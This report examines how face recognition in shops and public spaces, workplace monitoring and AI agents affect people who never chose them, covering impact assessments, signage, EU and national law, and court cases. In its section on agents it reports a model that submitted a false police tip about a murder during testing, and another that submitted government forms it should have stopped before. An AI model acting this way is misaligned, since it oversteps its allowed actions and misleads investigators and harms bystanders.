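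The error rate can also mislead. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the system leaves 99.99% of innocent passers-by alone, even though more than a third of its alerts would be for the wrong person. This assumption is plausible, since about three in ten alerts in the New Zealand supermarket trial did not become confirmed matches, though not every unconfirmed alert is false.

The same people also pass the cameras repeatedly, and false alerts probably aren't spread evenly among them. Someone who resembles a face on the watchlist is likely to set off the system again and again, while most commuters never do. If false alerts occurred at random, a commuter who passed the cameras twice on each of 250 working days would have about a 5% chance of at least one in a year.

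Averages also hide differences between groups. If 10,000 of the passers-by belong to an ethnic minority and receive five of the ten false alerts, their false alert rate is 0.05%, about nine times the rate for everyone else. A report that gives only the overall rate of 0.01% would not show this difference.

Finding the gap requires data on ethnicity, which the camera operator does not have and passers-by may not want it to collect. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets deployers process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases, but does not itself require them to look for those biases. A deployer that would rather not hold such data can test the system on volunteers from different groups before switching it on, although the system will probably make fewer errors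 on volunteers facing a good camera in good light than on a crowd in the rain.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires some of this work, and Britain kept the relevant article after leaving the EU. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This covers large-scale, systematic monitoring of places open to the public, which describes the station cameras well. It also covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them, as some workplace scoring does.

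The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to the people whose data it uses and the measures against them. If the risk would remain high, the organisation must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

Article 35(9) also requires the organisation to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate". The qualification is reasonable in some cases, since nobody can interview 100,000 passers-by, and consulting suspected fraudsters about a fraud detector would defeat its purpose. But the organisation itself decides what is appropriate, and it may decide that consultation rarely is. Large numbers are a weaker excuse when the organisation can consult representatives instead. An employer can meet a union, and a station operator can meet a passengers' group. European data protection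 authorities advised in 2017 that an organisation should record why it did not seek views, or why it went ahead against the views it received. Someone checking an assessment should look for that record. If the file contains neither views nor a reason for their absence, the organisation probably never considered whether to consult anyone.

Article 35 has a larger gap for non-users. It applies only to the processing of personal data, so it does not cover a turbine that keeps residents awake without processing any.

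Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, and identify the categories of people it is likely to affect. They must then set out the risks to each category, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. This comes much closer to the four trails, since deployers consider who is affected before they consider anyone's data.

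But the duty falls only on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would not usually cover a supermarket or a private warehouse. Article 27 also exempts high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A city that used AI as a safety component in its traffic lights would therefore not have to list the pedestrians, even though it is a public body.

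One defence of the exemption is that safety components exist to prevent accidents and engineers already assess them under other rules. This is reasonable for a sensor that shuts down an overheating transformer, but weaker for software that decides which district loses power first, because that software can work perfectly and still treat one district unfairly. Some infrastructure software may fall outside the high-risk category altogether. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties, provided a failure would not endanger health or safety.

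Article 27 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament and national ministers formally adopted the change in June, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, and it entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. The new dates are:

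- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics and employment. This is the date that matters for Article 27.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay is meant to ensure that technical standards and other support are ready before the duties begin. Until then, people affected by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR. The GDPR may also change, since a separate proposal to amend data protection law was before the Parliament in May 2026.

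### How good the assessments are

There is little evidence on the quality of impact assessments, partly because the GDPR does not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders often see one only after a dispute. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found a police force's assessment of live face recognition deficient, although a lower court had accepted it. The assessment assumed that the cameras did not violate the right to privacy, and so failed to address officers' wide discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the system.

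Research on bias audits, a narrower kind of document, suggests that many deployers publish nothing. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post an audit comparing results by sex and ethnicity. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The law lets employers judge whether their software is covered, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. Article 35 of the GDPR likewise leaves an organisation to make the first judgement about whether its data processing is high-risk and therefore requires an impact assessment.

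None of this shows whether a good assessment prevents harm. Changes the deployer made because of the assessment, such as moving a camera, removing people from a watchlist or cancelling the purchase, are a more useful sign than the document's length.

### When software acts on strangers

Downstream acts are much harder to trace when the system chooses them itself. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It has a user, so it is not ambient in the usual sense, but its actions can affect people who never asked for it. For example, a booking agent might cancel another passenger's trip, or a workplace agent might edit a colleague's record.

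*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how much the public can learn about such systems. It reviewed 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The documents were chosen because they had enough detail to study, and one main coder recorded whether each function was clearly present, partly present, unclear or absent. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 documents. Only one document clearly described how someone could challenge an action and obtain a review, and it was a general work on contestable AI design that did not describe a working agent. In contrast, 40 documents clearly showed which tools an agent could use, and 37 showed how it recorded its actions.

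The sample is not representative, and no second coder checked the results independently. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the systems may have controls that the documents leave out. Most of the documents are research papers, and a paper on how well an agent fills in forms is unlikely to describe a complaints process. So the study cannot show how often deployed agents leave outsiders without recourse. It does show that a deployer can read a lot about an agent, including that it affects other people, and still not learn how those people would find out about it or object.

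On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic, which makes the model, had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, including one on the police site. The model wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators.

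Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Those rules protect website owners, account holders and anyone whose money or data the model might use, but they do not obviously protect a detective who reads tips, a bereaved family, or a man in the neighbourhood who fits a description.

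Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes this among cases with "minimal real-world impact". That is a reasonable description of the outcome, but it is less reassuring about the precautions, because a spam filter on the police site stopped the tip, and the police did not explain why the filter had caught this one.

Anthropic could not have listed in advance every person behind a random selection of webpages, but it could have listed kinds of action. Reading a page usually affects nobody, whereas submitting a form usually sends words to a person who may act on them. A deployer that cannot identify the people its system might affect can restrict what the system does, by using copies of websites or by requiring approval before anything leaves the test. Shi and DiFranzo recommend requiring approval before actions that are hard to reverse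 or that affect people other than the user. They advise against requiring it at every step, since people soon click through without reading.

Written instructions may not be enough. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. A technical block on submissions would not depend on the model following instructions, although it would also prevent some harmless tests.

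ABC News reports that Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They have not disclosed which murder the tip was about, so the victim's relatives can learn of the tip only if someone tells them.

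## Giving notice in shops, streets and public buildings

A deployer that has listed the people its system affects still has to tell them, and in a public place most of them are strangers whose attention is elsewhere. A notice works if people see it before the system senses them, understand what it means for them, and can then act on it, for example by taking another route or disputing a match. Sainsbury's staff pointed Warren Rajah to the poster in the window only when he asked why they were throwing him out.

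| Means | When people learn | Who learns | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Before exposure, if it stands well ahead of the camera | Anyone who looks up and can read it | Too small, too vague or too late |
| Layered notice: a short sign, with the full text online or at a desk | The essentials before, the rest on request | Mostly people who already have a question | A dead link, or staff who know nothing |
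| Light on a device | During exposure | People nearby who know what the light means | Daylight, distraction or a strip of tape |
| Public register | At any time | Journalists, campaigners and curious residents | Missing entries |
| Individual message | Afterwards | People the deployer can identify | Too late to avoid the system |

Signs are the only practical way to reach passing strangers in advance, but individual messages matter most for the few people a system singles out. In England, anyone the police search can already ask for a copy of the search record within three months. A similar slip after a face recognition stop could give the time, the reason for the stop and an address for complaints.

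Such a slip matters more when cameras are portable, because nobody can put up signs in advance everywhere an officer might use one. Privacy International (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police has begun a six-month trial of face recognition on 100 officers' mobile devices.

### Whether people notice and understand

There are few direct tests of face recognition signs in working shops, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects. In 2022 staff from the Australian consumer group CHOICE visited branches of Kmart and Bunnings, two large retailers that were using face recognition. They found signs at the entrances, but CHOICE's Kate Bower told ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, that most shoppers would have missed them. In a CHOICE survey of just over 1,000 Australians that year, 76% said they did not know retailers used the technology, and 83% wanted retailers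 to inform customers properly. The survey did not question people who had just walked past a sign, so it is better evidence of general awareness than of how well the signs work.

People can miss a sign even when they have a reason to look for one. *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems* (Galea, Xie and Lawrence, 2014) reports that only 38% of people in a simulated emergency noticed a conventional exit sign in front of them, while 77% noticed the sign when it had moving lights. Shoppers have much less reason to look for a privacy notice.

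People are less likely to notice a small light when they are busy. Portnoff and colleagues tested the light beside a laptop's camera in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015). When it came on, 45% of participants working on the laptop noticed it, compared with only 5% of those doing a paper task in front of the laptop. A large on-screen warning raised the figures to 93% and 59%. A light on a stranger's smart glasses is probably harder to notice than one on a laptop, because the glasses are further away and they move.

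When Facebook launched camera glasses with Ray-Ban in 2021, the Irish and Italian data protection authorities complained that the companies had not shown by field testing that the recording light worked as notice. Koelle, Wolf and Boll suspected that status lights are hard to notice, understand and trust, so for *Beyond LED Status Lights* (2018) they asked design experts for alternatives and had 12 specialists evaluate the ideas. The light has since become harder to trust, because a hobbyist was selling a $60 modification that disables it on Meta's glasses, according to 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta's Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* (2025). Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés for *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), and participants were interested in being asked before someone recorded them.

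Even people who read a notice may misunderstand it. Bunnings tells shoppers in New Zealand that "match accuracy will be at least 93%". The 93% is probably a similarity score, meaning how closely two images must resemble each other before the software raises an alert, but a reader could easily conclude that the system gets 7% of shoppers wrong. At that error rate, the Foodstuffs North Island trial would have produced nearly 16 million false alerts from its 226 million scans, when it actually produced 1,742 alerts in total. Shoppers would learn more if the notice gave the number of alerts last month and how many were wrong.

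The sign should also state the purpose of the footage. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Did you know this camera tracks your mood?"*, followed 123 people for ten days and asked how they would feel about various kinds of video analysis in places they had visited. Their comfort varied with what the footage was for and who would receive it, and a sign with only the words "CCTV in operation" leaves out both of these details.

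### What is missing from the registers

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. A register can give far more information than a sign, but only people who suspect that a system exists will look it up. Registers are also incomplete. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the public register. In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted 33 records in the government's register in January 2025, almost a year after ministers had made its use compulsory for departments.

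Both registers have grown since, but only an independent count of the systems, like the one the Dutch auditors made, can show how much is still missing. Which systems a city lists also matters, because it could fill its register with parking software and leave out welfare fraud detection. Cath and Jansen argue in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, which listed only a few systems, encouraged "ethics theater".

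Amsterdam has a separate register for sensors in public space, and since December 2021 it has required companies as well as public bodies to report theirs. A sensor register suits ambient AI better than a list of government algorithms because a resident who notices a box on a lamppost can look up who owns it.

### What the law requires on the spot

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data from someone must tell them, at that moment, who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. This is too much for a sign at a door, so the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, recommends a layered notice in its 2019 guidelines on video devices. The sign should be at about eye level, where people can read it before they enter the monitored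 area. It should state the purpose, the deployer's identity, people's rights and whatever would surprise them most, and tell them where to find the rest.

Article 14 covers data obtained from a source other than the person, and its rules are looser. The organisation can take up to a month to give notice, and it can skip individual notice where this would need disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that camera operators cannot rely on Article 14 for the footage they record, even though the people filmed do not hand anything over. The case concerned body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, and the court held that a camera collects data directly from the person it films, so Article 13 applies. Article 14 still applies when one shop passes a suspect's photograph to another for a watchlist. The second shop must normally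 notify that person, though it may not have an address for them.

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to tell the people exposed to a system that it is operating, at the latest when exposure begins. An advertising screen that guesses the sex of passers-by from their faces would usually need a notice. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime, and it does not cover software that only matches faces against a watchlist, because matching identifies people rather than sorting them into categories. Deployers do not have to offer people a way to avoid the system.

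Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of most kinds of high-risk system to tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so this requirement will apply from December 2027. It could cover face recognition in shops, because the Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk. But the article sets no deadline for the notice, and a retailer might argue that the system helps to make decisions only about people who trigger an alert. Everyone else would then depend on Article 13 of the GDPR for notice.

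### Bunnings and Kmart

Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, scanned the faces of everyone who entered 62 of its stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a database of people it considered a risk. Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against the company in 2024, but the Administrative Review Tribunal reversed part of that ruling on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*).

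The tribunal ruled against Bunnings on its signs. The company had two notices at every entrance and a privacy poster inside, but the tribunal held that a retailer of its size, handling such sensitive data, should have been more specific about the technology, its purpose and the consequences for customers. Generic "video surveillance" wording was inadequate, according to Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act*. The tribunal also faulted Bunnings for having no formal privacy risk assessment, and rejected its argument that holding each image for only 4.17 milliseconds did not amount to "collecting" faces.

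Bunnings won because the tribunal accepted that its system was a necessary and proportionate response to serious violence and theft by repeat offenders, in shops that sell axes and drills. That also decided the question of consent, which Bunnings had not obtained, because Australian law excuses this in certain situations. Lawyers describe the exception differently. Klimt and colleagues cite serious threats to life, health or safety, while Bright Law's *Case note* refers to unlawful activity. A retailer that wants cameras only to stop petty theft would need to know which description is right.

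The commissioner did not appeal, and called the ruling a "useful case study, rather than a green light" in *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, published by the commissioner's office, the OAIC. The OAIC updated its guidance for retailers in the middle of the year. *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Bunnings announced on 1 December that it would install face recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027, and delete unmatched faces within two seconds. Bunnings will tell customers when they enter (Daffey, 2026, *Tom Elliott questions how Bunnings will enforce facial recognition rollout*), but that would be too late if the cameras already cover the doorway.

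Kmart, which has the same owner, used face recognition between June 2020 and July 2022 to catch people making fraudulent refund claims. Signs at its entrances mentioned the technology (The New Daily, 2025), but in August 2025 the commissioner ruled that Kmart had broken the law. It had not sought consent, and the commissioner did not accept that it needed to scan everyone who came in. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that even if the system was "effective and convenient", that was not enough to make the collection necessary.

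Kmart's owner replied that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, while other threatening incidents rose by 28%. If the rise is real, something other than the cameras' removal probably caused much of it, because it began two years after Kmart had switched them off. Kmart has asked the tribunal to review the ruling, and the hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

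The law firm Holding Redlich concludes from the Bunnings case that, with adequate notice, the company might have been able to argue that customers consented by walking in. If that is right, a good enough sign could replace proof of necessity, and Kmart could have scanned everyone for refund fraud if its signs had been clear enough. Even Raz's looser account of consent would not support this argument where the shop is the only one in town, and a regulator that accepted it there would be treating notice as permission.

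### The supermarkets in New Zealand

New Zealand's privacy commissioner viewed the Foodstuffs North Island trial more favourably. The commissioner's inquiry found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, which requires reasonable steps to tell people about the collection of their data but does not require their consent. On necessity, the commissioner considered the intrusion high but thought the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. Shops deleted unmatched faces quickly, did not share watchlists, and had two trained staff check each alert. An independent evaluation estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. The mistaken approaches to nine shoppers happened despite these safeguards.

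New Zealand has since tightened its rules on notice. A code on biometrics came into force in November 2025, and organisations already using such systems had until August 2026 to comply. The code requires organisations to tell people clearly about each purpose for using biometrics and whether there is an alternative. Bunnings had face recognition in all its stores there by July, and Bunnings (2026) reports that 69% of its New Zealand staff think it has improved safety. This is relevant to whether the system is necessary, but a company's survey of its own staff is weak evidence, and the survey did not cover whether shoppers had seen a sign.

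### Police cameras in Britain

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017, and again at a protest the following March. The force put large notices about 100 metres from its cameras and handed out smaller ones, but Bridges said he saw no sign in December before he came within range. The Court of Appeal, which found the force's impact assessment deficient in 2020, also thought it reasonable to suppose that many people did not know the force had scanned their faces.

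Bridges won on three of his five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020), none of which concerned signs. The court faulted the assessment and found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force had not met its equality duty. Bridges lost on proportionality, where the court held that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because the cameras affect many others too. Scanlon also refuses to add up different people's small complaints, though here that helps the deployer. Consent played no part because the police relied on their legal powers.

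The Court of Appeal also noted that a force's own policy can count as law for these purposes only if the force publishes it. Publishing the policy gives the public a kind of notice, and the next big case concerned the quality of that notice. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, officers held him for more than 20 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, argued that the force's policy still left officers too much discretion.

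In April 2026, the High Court upheld the London police's policy on facial recognition cameras in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), because the policy sets clear limits on why, where and against whom officers can use them. Officers can use the cameras in crime hotspots, for example, which the force finds by dividing London into hexagons and taking those in the top quarter for crime in each command area. Londoners who have read the policy know this rule, but they still need a sign to know that a camera van is nearby.

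The court did not rule on signs or consent. Because the claimants did not challenge proportionality, the court never considered whether the scanning was necessary, as Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. Thompson intends to appeal. The judges also declined to say whether the policy could cover permanent cameras, but the police have gone ahead with them. In a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people (SC Media, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*, 2026). The force planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

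Fixed cameras need a different kind of sign. People who pass the same notice every day soon stop noticing it, and unless it shows when the system is on, it will often be wrong. Bunnings had a similar problem when it switched its cameras off but kept mentioning face recognition on its signs while the regulator investigated. According to SBS's *Bunnings denies reintroducing facial recognition technology amid privacy investigation*, it later had to deny that the system was back.

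The government has promised legislation on police use, but the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) did not propose new rules for shops. Page criticises this omission in *Two cameras, two rules*. A shopper in Croydon could pass a police camera outside a store and a private one inside it, each subject to different rules.

### Notice with no way out

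Critics of signs argue that notice is worthless to people who cannot avoid the system. Someone who needs food from the only supermarket in town will be scanned whether or not they read the sign, and the retailer may later use it to claim that they agreed. Notice can even make people worse off. Carlo says she now avoids protests where the police use face recognition, and a sign does not let her attend unobserved.

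The Australian cases best show that notices can matter even when few people act on them. Hardly any shoppers acted on the small signs at Kmart and Bunnings, but CHOICE did, and it published its findings in 2022. CHOICE's *Kmart's facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules* records that these findings prompted the regulator's investigation. That investigation led to both rulings. In London, the Metropolitan Police had published its policy, so Thompson and Carlo could challenge its wording. After they began their claim, the force narrowed the policy and stopped allowing officers to put people on a watchlist merely as "victims" or "associates". Thompson and Carlo later lost in court, but the narrower policy stayed. Journalists can also help people make a choice when an announcement doesn't offer one. TechRadar's *If you visit the London Underground, your face may be scanned*,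 for example, gave readers advice on avoiding a trial there.

Notice is therefore worth having even without an alternative, because it lets other people hold the deployer to account. But this accountability has limits. Bunnings had been scanning faces for more than three years before CHOICE published anything, and few towns have a consumer group with enough staff to visit shops. The shopper at the door gained nothing directly, and after the dispute Australian shoppers will face more cameras than before, with better signs. A deployer should not count notice without an alternative as giving the shopper a choice.

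People need different information from a face recognition sign. A shopper deciding whether to go in mostly needs to know that the system is there and where to find an entrance without it. A journalist or lawyer needs the deployer's legal name, the supplier, the purpose and the date the system started. Someone bringing a claim two years later needs proof of the sign's wording that day, so the deployer should keep dated photographs of every version.

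### Checks on site

A reviewer can do most of the following in an afternoon, without access to the software.

1. **Walk in by every entrance**, including the car park and the lift. Mark where you can first read the sign and where the camera can first capture a face, asking the operator to show you the live picture. The sign should come first, with enough room to turn round. Repeat this at wheelchair height and after dark.
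2. **Ask 20 people just inside what the cameras do.** This is a rough test. If four of them mention face recognition, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, but that is already enough to show that most people have missed the sign.
3. **Read the wording literally.** It should name the technology, the purpose and the deployer, and tell people what happens after a match. "We may use" is a fault if the system is running.
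4. **Follow the directions.** Scan the code, ring the number and ask someone at the till how to dispute a match. Time how long it takes to reach a person who can answer, and check that they work for the organisation responsible.
5. **Use the alternative.** If the sign offers a route or an entrance without cameras, take it, and see whether it is open, step-free and really outside the cameras' view.
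6. **Compare the sign with the system.** Ask for the log of when face recognition was on during the past month, and look for hours when it ran without a notice or the notice was up without it.
7. **Compare the register with the street.** Start from the cameras and sensors you can see and look for each one in the register, because working from the register outwards will never reveal a missing entry.
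8. **Ask for the paper that a flagged person receives.** If staff have nothing to hand over, the people with most to dispute leave with the least information.

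## Informing and consulting workers about monitoring

An employer can give its workers much better notice than a shop can give its customers. It knows the name of everyone its software monitors and can hand each of them a document before the monitoring starts. Its workers see one another every day, and many have a union or an elected council that can study the document and reply to it. But few workers can refuse to be monitored, because they can't afford to lose their jobs.

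### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that employees can almost never give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on their employer. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent give an example of an exception, in which a film crew wants to shoot in an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for their consent and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere. Their consent is valid because they lose nothing by refusing, whereas a warehouse picker who refuses to use a scanner that monitors their work has no equivalent job to move to.

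Asking workers for consent can itself break the law. In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined the Greek arm of the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly because the firm had told staff it was relying on their consent when it was really processing their data on other grounds. German law leaves slightly more room for consent, accepting that it may be free when the worker gains something by it or when both sides want the same thing, as with a sensor that warns a picker about back strain and sends nothing to the manager.

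A software engineer with three job offers loses little from the presumption, even if they find it patronising, because the employer may still monitor them if it can justify doing so.

To justify monitoring, the employer needs a lawful basis under the GDPR other than consent. For instance, it must record hours to pay wages, and the law requires haulage firms to log driving time. For productivity scoring, the usual basis is "legitimate interests". The employer has to identify a real purpose, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and show that the workers' interests do not outweigh it.

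The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar proportionality test in *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer for private chats on a work messaging account, after confronting him with a 45-page transcript that included messages to his fiancée and brother. The court held that Romania's judges had failed to protect his privacy. They should have asked whether he knew beforehand that the company might read his messages, how far the monitoring went, why the company was monitoring him and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The company had banned personal use of its computers, but such a ban does not inform workers that their employer may read their messages.

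Collective rights let workers refuse monitoring as a group, which a proportionality test cannot do. A picker who refuses alone may lose their job, but a works council can refuse on behalf of all 200 workers, and the law usually protects its members from dismissal for doing so. The GDPR leaves room for such rights by letting national laws and collective agreements set more specific rules for employment.

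### Amazon's scanners in France

A long dispute over Amazon's French warehouses shows what the proportionality test catches. The company had 6,200 permanent employees there at the time of the investigation, according to the law firm BCLP, as well as temporary staff. Software turned each worker's scans into measures of quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objects to three indicators in particular:

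- "Stow machine gun" signalled an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste leads to mistakes.
- "Idle time" signalled ten minutes or more without a scan.
- "Latency" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that a business under such tight constraints could use scanners to run its warehouses, but it objected that a worker might have to justify every pause, however short. It also thought Amazon kept far more data than it needed, because the system stored every indicator for every worker for 31 days. In the CNIL's view, supervisors could spot someone in difficulty from live data, and weekly summaries would be enough for appraisals and training. Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) reports Amazon's reply that such systems are standard in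 the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency.

Amazon won much of its appeal on 23 December 2025, when the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The court found that "stow machine gun" did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the ten-minute threshold was long enough to avoid flagging ordinary pauses. It also described "latency" more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. Under that description, the indicator would mostly catch people who extended their breaks, whereas the CNIL's description meant a picker might have to explain stopping for a drink of water.

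The court upheld the finding on storage because Amazon had not shown why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days. It called this "serious negligence". Amazon had not contested several other breaches. Until April 2020, for example, it did not make sure temporary workers received the privacy policy before it collected their data.

An employer therefore has to justify each indicator, and how long it keeps each one, separately. Anyone checking a system should also find out exactly when an indicator triggers, because the CNIL and the court disagreed about that and reached opposite conclusions. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists employee monitoring among the main subjects of its penalties in 2025. But the French ruling came more than six years after the inspections. It still allows Amazon to time its pickers, and the test did not require the company to ask them what pace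 they could sustain.

### Laws that require notice

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour. The article does not require employers to consult workers, though national rules may. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the duty to inform now starts on 2 December 2027.

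Connecticut has required employers to give written notice of most electronic monitoring since 1998. The notice must say what kinds of monitoring the employer may use, but the employer can simply post it where employees will see it. The maximum penalty for a first offence is $500. The state's 2026 Act also relies on notice, so a Connecticut employer can do most of what the law requires by describing its system accurately, even if the system is harsh.

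Notice is more useful when it must state the numbers workers have to meet. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota and the consequences of missing it, and has banned quotas that prevent rest or toilet breaks. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not providing these descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and said it did not use fixed quotas, but the commissioner's view was that a system comparing workers with their peers is still a quota. Such a system may be worse for workers than a fixed quota, because they cannot know during a shift how fast their peers will have worked by the end of it.

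### California's limits on software managers

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on AI at work (CBS News, *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). The most important is SB 947. Its sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), says it bans employers from using AI to discipline or dismiss workers unless a person oversees the decision and other data supports it. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

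SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the enacted version requires an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone to give that person written notice afterwards. The employee can then ask for a description of the data behind the decision, and the employer may not retaliate. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) adds that remedies can include reinstatement.

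The legislature removed several protections from the bill before passing it. Earlier drafts gave workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data, while the final law gives them only a description. Those drafts also let workers sue for damages and covered "deactivation", the usual word for shutting a gig worker out of an app. The word "primarily" is another weakness, because a manager can say that the score was only one of several considerations, and the employee would have to dispute that without having seen the score.

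A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement contains certain terms, including protection from some kinds of AI oversight. A strong union could use the waiver to negotiate better terms than the law provides, but a weak one might be pressured into waiving the law for little in return.

Newsom also signed two narrower laws on surveillance that day. According to the federation, AB 1883 bans surveillance tools that recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states or collect their neural data, and AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Unless the laws set another date, they would take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's default rule for statutes signed in September. The EU has banned AI that infers emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes.

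AB 1898, a separate bill on notice, is not among those the federation lists as signed that day. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, which is too late for a worker who would have slowed down to protect an injured wrist or asked for a different task. California's privacy regulations will partly fill this gap from January 2027, when businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before they use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, including those about employment. Employers may dispute how far this requirement applies, because SB 947 exempts those who comply with its notice rules from "substantially similar" rules elsewhere in state law.

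### Works councils and union inspectors

German employers with a works council have needed its agreement since 1972 to introduce technical equipment meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an independent chair decides. The employer must wait for an agreement or decision before introducing the equipment, and the council can go to court to enforce this. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert, hired at the employer's expense, as necessary when a council has to assess AI.

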